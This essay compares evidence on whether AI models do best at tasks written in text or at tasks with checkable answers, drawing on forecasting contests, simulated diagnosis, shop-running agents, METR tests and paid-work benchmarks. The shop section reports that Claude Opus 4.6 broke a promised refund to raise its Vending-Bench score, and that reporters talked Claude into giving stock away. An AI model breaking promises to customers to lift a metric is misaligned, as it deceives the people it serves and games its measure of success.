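In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took six of the top ten places, including the top four. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the typical bot remains much worse than the professionals.

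People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions per season, such as who will win elections in Nepal. In spring 2026, people came first and second and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AFP reported that bots took the top two places in the summer contest. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that he now thinks the models reason through questions as a skilled forecaster does, though he also works with a company that makes a forecasting bot.

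Results from a second test, ForecastBench, are harder to interpret. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares bots with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. *The copier line* raises a more basic objection, that the test shows forecasters the current market price for some questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A program could therefore score well by copying the price, which other people had worked out.

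The Metaculus results favour the text explanation over the quick-checking one, because the bots caught up with professionals in a field where answers take weeks or months to arrive. But developers can avoid that wait by training a model whose data ended in 2025 on questions that were resolved in 2026. Forecasting then offers verifiable rewards as quickly as mathematics does, although there are fewer good questions. Unless a bot's developer says how it trained the underlying model, the bot's success doesn't show that a model can do without such rewards.

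### Diagnosis in simulated cases

MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and argue about the diagnosis. In a version of the study Microsoft posted in 2025, one language model had the case file and released a finding only when the agents asked for it. A second model compared the agents' final diagnosis with the published one.

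Microsoft published new results in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, got 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right. Doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches got 36% right, and doctors without them got 22%. On cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

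Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the doctors were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. He also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Neither is a specialised medical model, which supports the view that language models are general.

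In a real hospital, a diagnosis can take months to confirm, and sometimes nobody ever finds out whether it was right. In the simulation, the answer is in a file, and a program can immediately compare it with the system's answer. Someone has also already written down what the rash looked like and what the scan showed. Because the simulated problem is both written down and quick to check, the results fit both explanations. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could test at least whether the system copes when answers come late.

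### AI agents that run shops

Almost everything about a vending machine business can be written as text, including orders, prices, complaints and the bank balance. Andon Labs simulates a year of running one in Vending-Bench 2. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, the best result at that time. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

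The task is checkable in one sense, because a computer can read the final balance instantly. But the balance is one number produced by thousands of decisions, so a low one doesn't show whether the model chose a bad supplier in March or set a foolish price in August. Reinforcement learning can still work with such a reward, but it needs many more attempts. The balance also leaves out things an owner would care about. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, which raised its score.

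Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, starting in March 2025. In the first month, Claude sold metal cubes for less than it paid and gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. By December, newer models with better tools had made the shop mostly profitable. But when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded Claude to give stock away, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

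These mistakes count against the text explanation, because staff talked to Claude in writing and people have written thousands of books about running a business. A year of practice dealing with customers who lie is much harder to find. But the experiments are old by the standards of the field, and the improvement between March and December 2025 suggests the weakness won't last.

### METR's tests of judgement

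*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest report, comes closer to separating the explanations because it keeps the text roughly constant and varies how easy the answers are to check. METR tested public models on tasks related to AI research. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the time horizon of the best models reached 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

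METR's human completion times are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

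Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, they designed tests of AI systems for METR's own researchers to use, but none of the designs was useful to the staff, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, they were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year before.

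Earlier evaluations found something similar. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

All of this work starts and ends in text, and philosophers have been writing down arguments for over two thousand years, so a lack of notation or written records is a poor explanation for these failures. The difficulty of checking answers is a better one. This conclusion is tentative, because METR has only a few judgement tasks, and designing a useful evaluation may be harder than writing code, since most people couldn't do it either.

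Mathematics allows a comparison within a single field. In March 2025, researchers asked leading models to write full proofs for that year's US olympiad. The models they first tested averaged less than 5%, although several did well in contests that ask only for a number. Both kinds of problem use the same notation, but proofs in ordinary language are much harder to mark automatically. By July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were writing proofs good enough for a gold medal at the international olympiad, so the difficulty of checking work seems to have held models back for only a few months.

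### Paid work

Two tests from autumn 2025 use the kind of work people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations, and most of the tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets or slides. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 real freelance projects, many of them in animation, architecture, product design and video. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

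| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a professional needs | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| What counts as success for a model | work as good as the professional's or better | work a client would accept |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

GPT-5 did far better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests needed human judges because no program could mark them. The most obvious difference is that the Index's freelance projects depend much more on how things look, sound and move. The gap in scores is some of the best evidence for the text explanation. But the freelance projects are also about four times as long and often require specialised design software. Judges most often rejected work on them for poor quality, and more than a third of the submissions were incomplete.

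Both tests compared models that are now more than a year old, and scores have since risen. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% on GDPval by December 2025. The newest figures on real work come from inside the AI companies. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with METR's chart. In the internal data, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

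Such enormous gaps are hard to blame on missing notation, since much of the work at an AI company is code and writing. Vague goals and a lack of automatic checks are likely causes. But an employee who assigns a task also knows things that nobody wrote down, such as why the team abandoned an earlier approach. A model may fail because nobody gave it this information, which would be a problem of missing text. The internal data aren't enough to separate these causes.

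### Video games and simulated control

A game can check a player's progress at once, even if nobody has written down how to play. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues published results in *Nature* for Dreamer, a system that learns a world model from experience and practises inside it. Dreamer isn't a language model. With the same settings, it did well on more than 150 tasks, including controlling simulated robots. It also learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without watching people play, helped by a reward for each of twelve milestones.

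Neural networks can therefore learn skills that have no notation if something scores their attempts. Language models have done worse at such skills. In VideoGameBench, a May 2025 test that uses games mostly from the 1990s, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.48% of the way through on average. It still got only 1.6% of the way when the games paused while it generated each response, so slow reactions weren't the main problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's later success at Pokémon FireRed is only a partial exception, because the game doesn't require quick reactions and fans have written detailed guides to every part of it.

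Checkable results were not enough for language models to master such games early, and Dreamer's success suggests that text is not necessary. The most likely explanation is that developers focused reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, where language models already succeeded often enough to learn from the rewards.

Language models can also help indirectly with skills that aren't written down. In 2023, Nvidia researchers had GPT-4 write the programs that score a simulated robot's attempts at a task. On 83% of 29 tasks, its programs led to better results than programs written by human experts, and one simulated hand learned to spin a pen. GPT-4 only wrote the scoring program, while a small network controlled the hand and learned the movements by practice.

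Simulations have the same drawback as ARC Prize's games when used as evidence about the physical world, because a simulator is also a program. It stores the exact position of every object as numbers, which makes the score easy to compute. A quick automatic check usually exists only where somebody has already described success in symbols, so even this part of the table doesn't fully separate the explanations.

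### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could separate the two effects by inventing a task that no model has met, such as steering a floating disc through unfamiliar currents. They would start with four copies of one multimodal model. Two copies would receive the situation in a complete written notation, and two would see only video. Within each pair, one copy would get an automatic reward after every attempt and the other would get occasional ratings from people. All four would have the same number of attempts and the same amount of computing. Suppose they ended up with these success rates:

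| | Automatic reward | Occasional ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | 80% | 50% |
| Video only | 70% | 40% |

Notation would then add 10 points on average, and automatic rewards would add 30. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of recorded examples would show how much plentiful data adds.

Razlighi and colleagues did part of this for chess and found almost no difference between FEN notation and pictures. But a picture of a chessboard is easy to turn into symbols, so chess can't show what happens when no notation is available.

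Predicting whether a wobbling ladder will slip could test whether models need text, or only checkable answers and plentiful data. Researchers could film thousands of loaded ladders on different floors, with a sensor to record whether each one slipped in the next ten seconds. A multimodal model would watch a clip, predict the outcome and receive a reward if it was right. Every answer would be checkable, though nobody would have to describe the sway or the creaking in words. If the model came to judge ladders as well as an experienced builder, the lack of a written description would not have been what held it back. If it stopped improving far below the builder's level, while a copy that received measured angles, loads and friction did well, that would be strong evidence for the text explanation.
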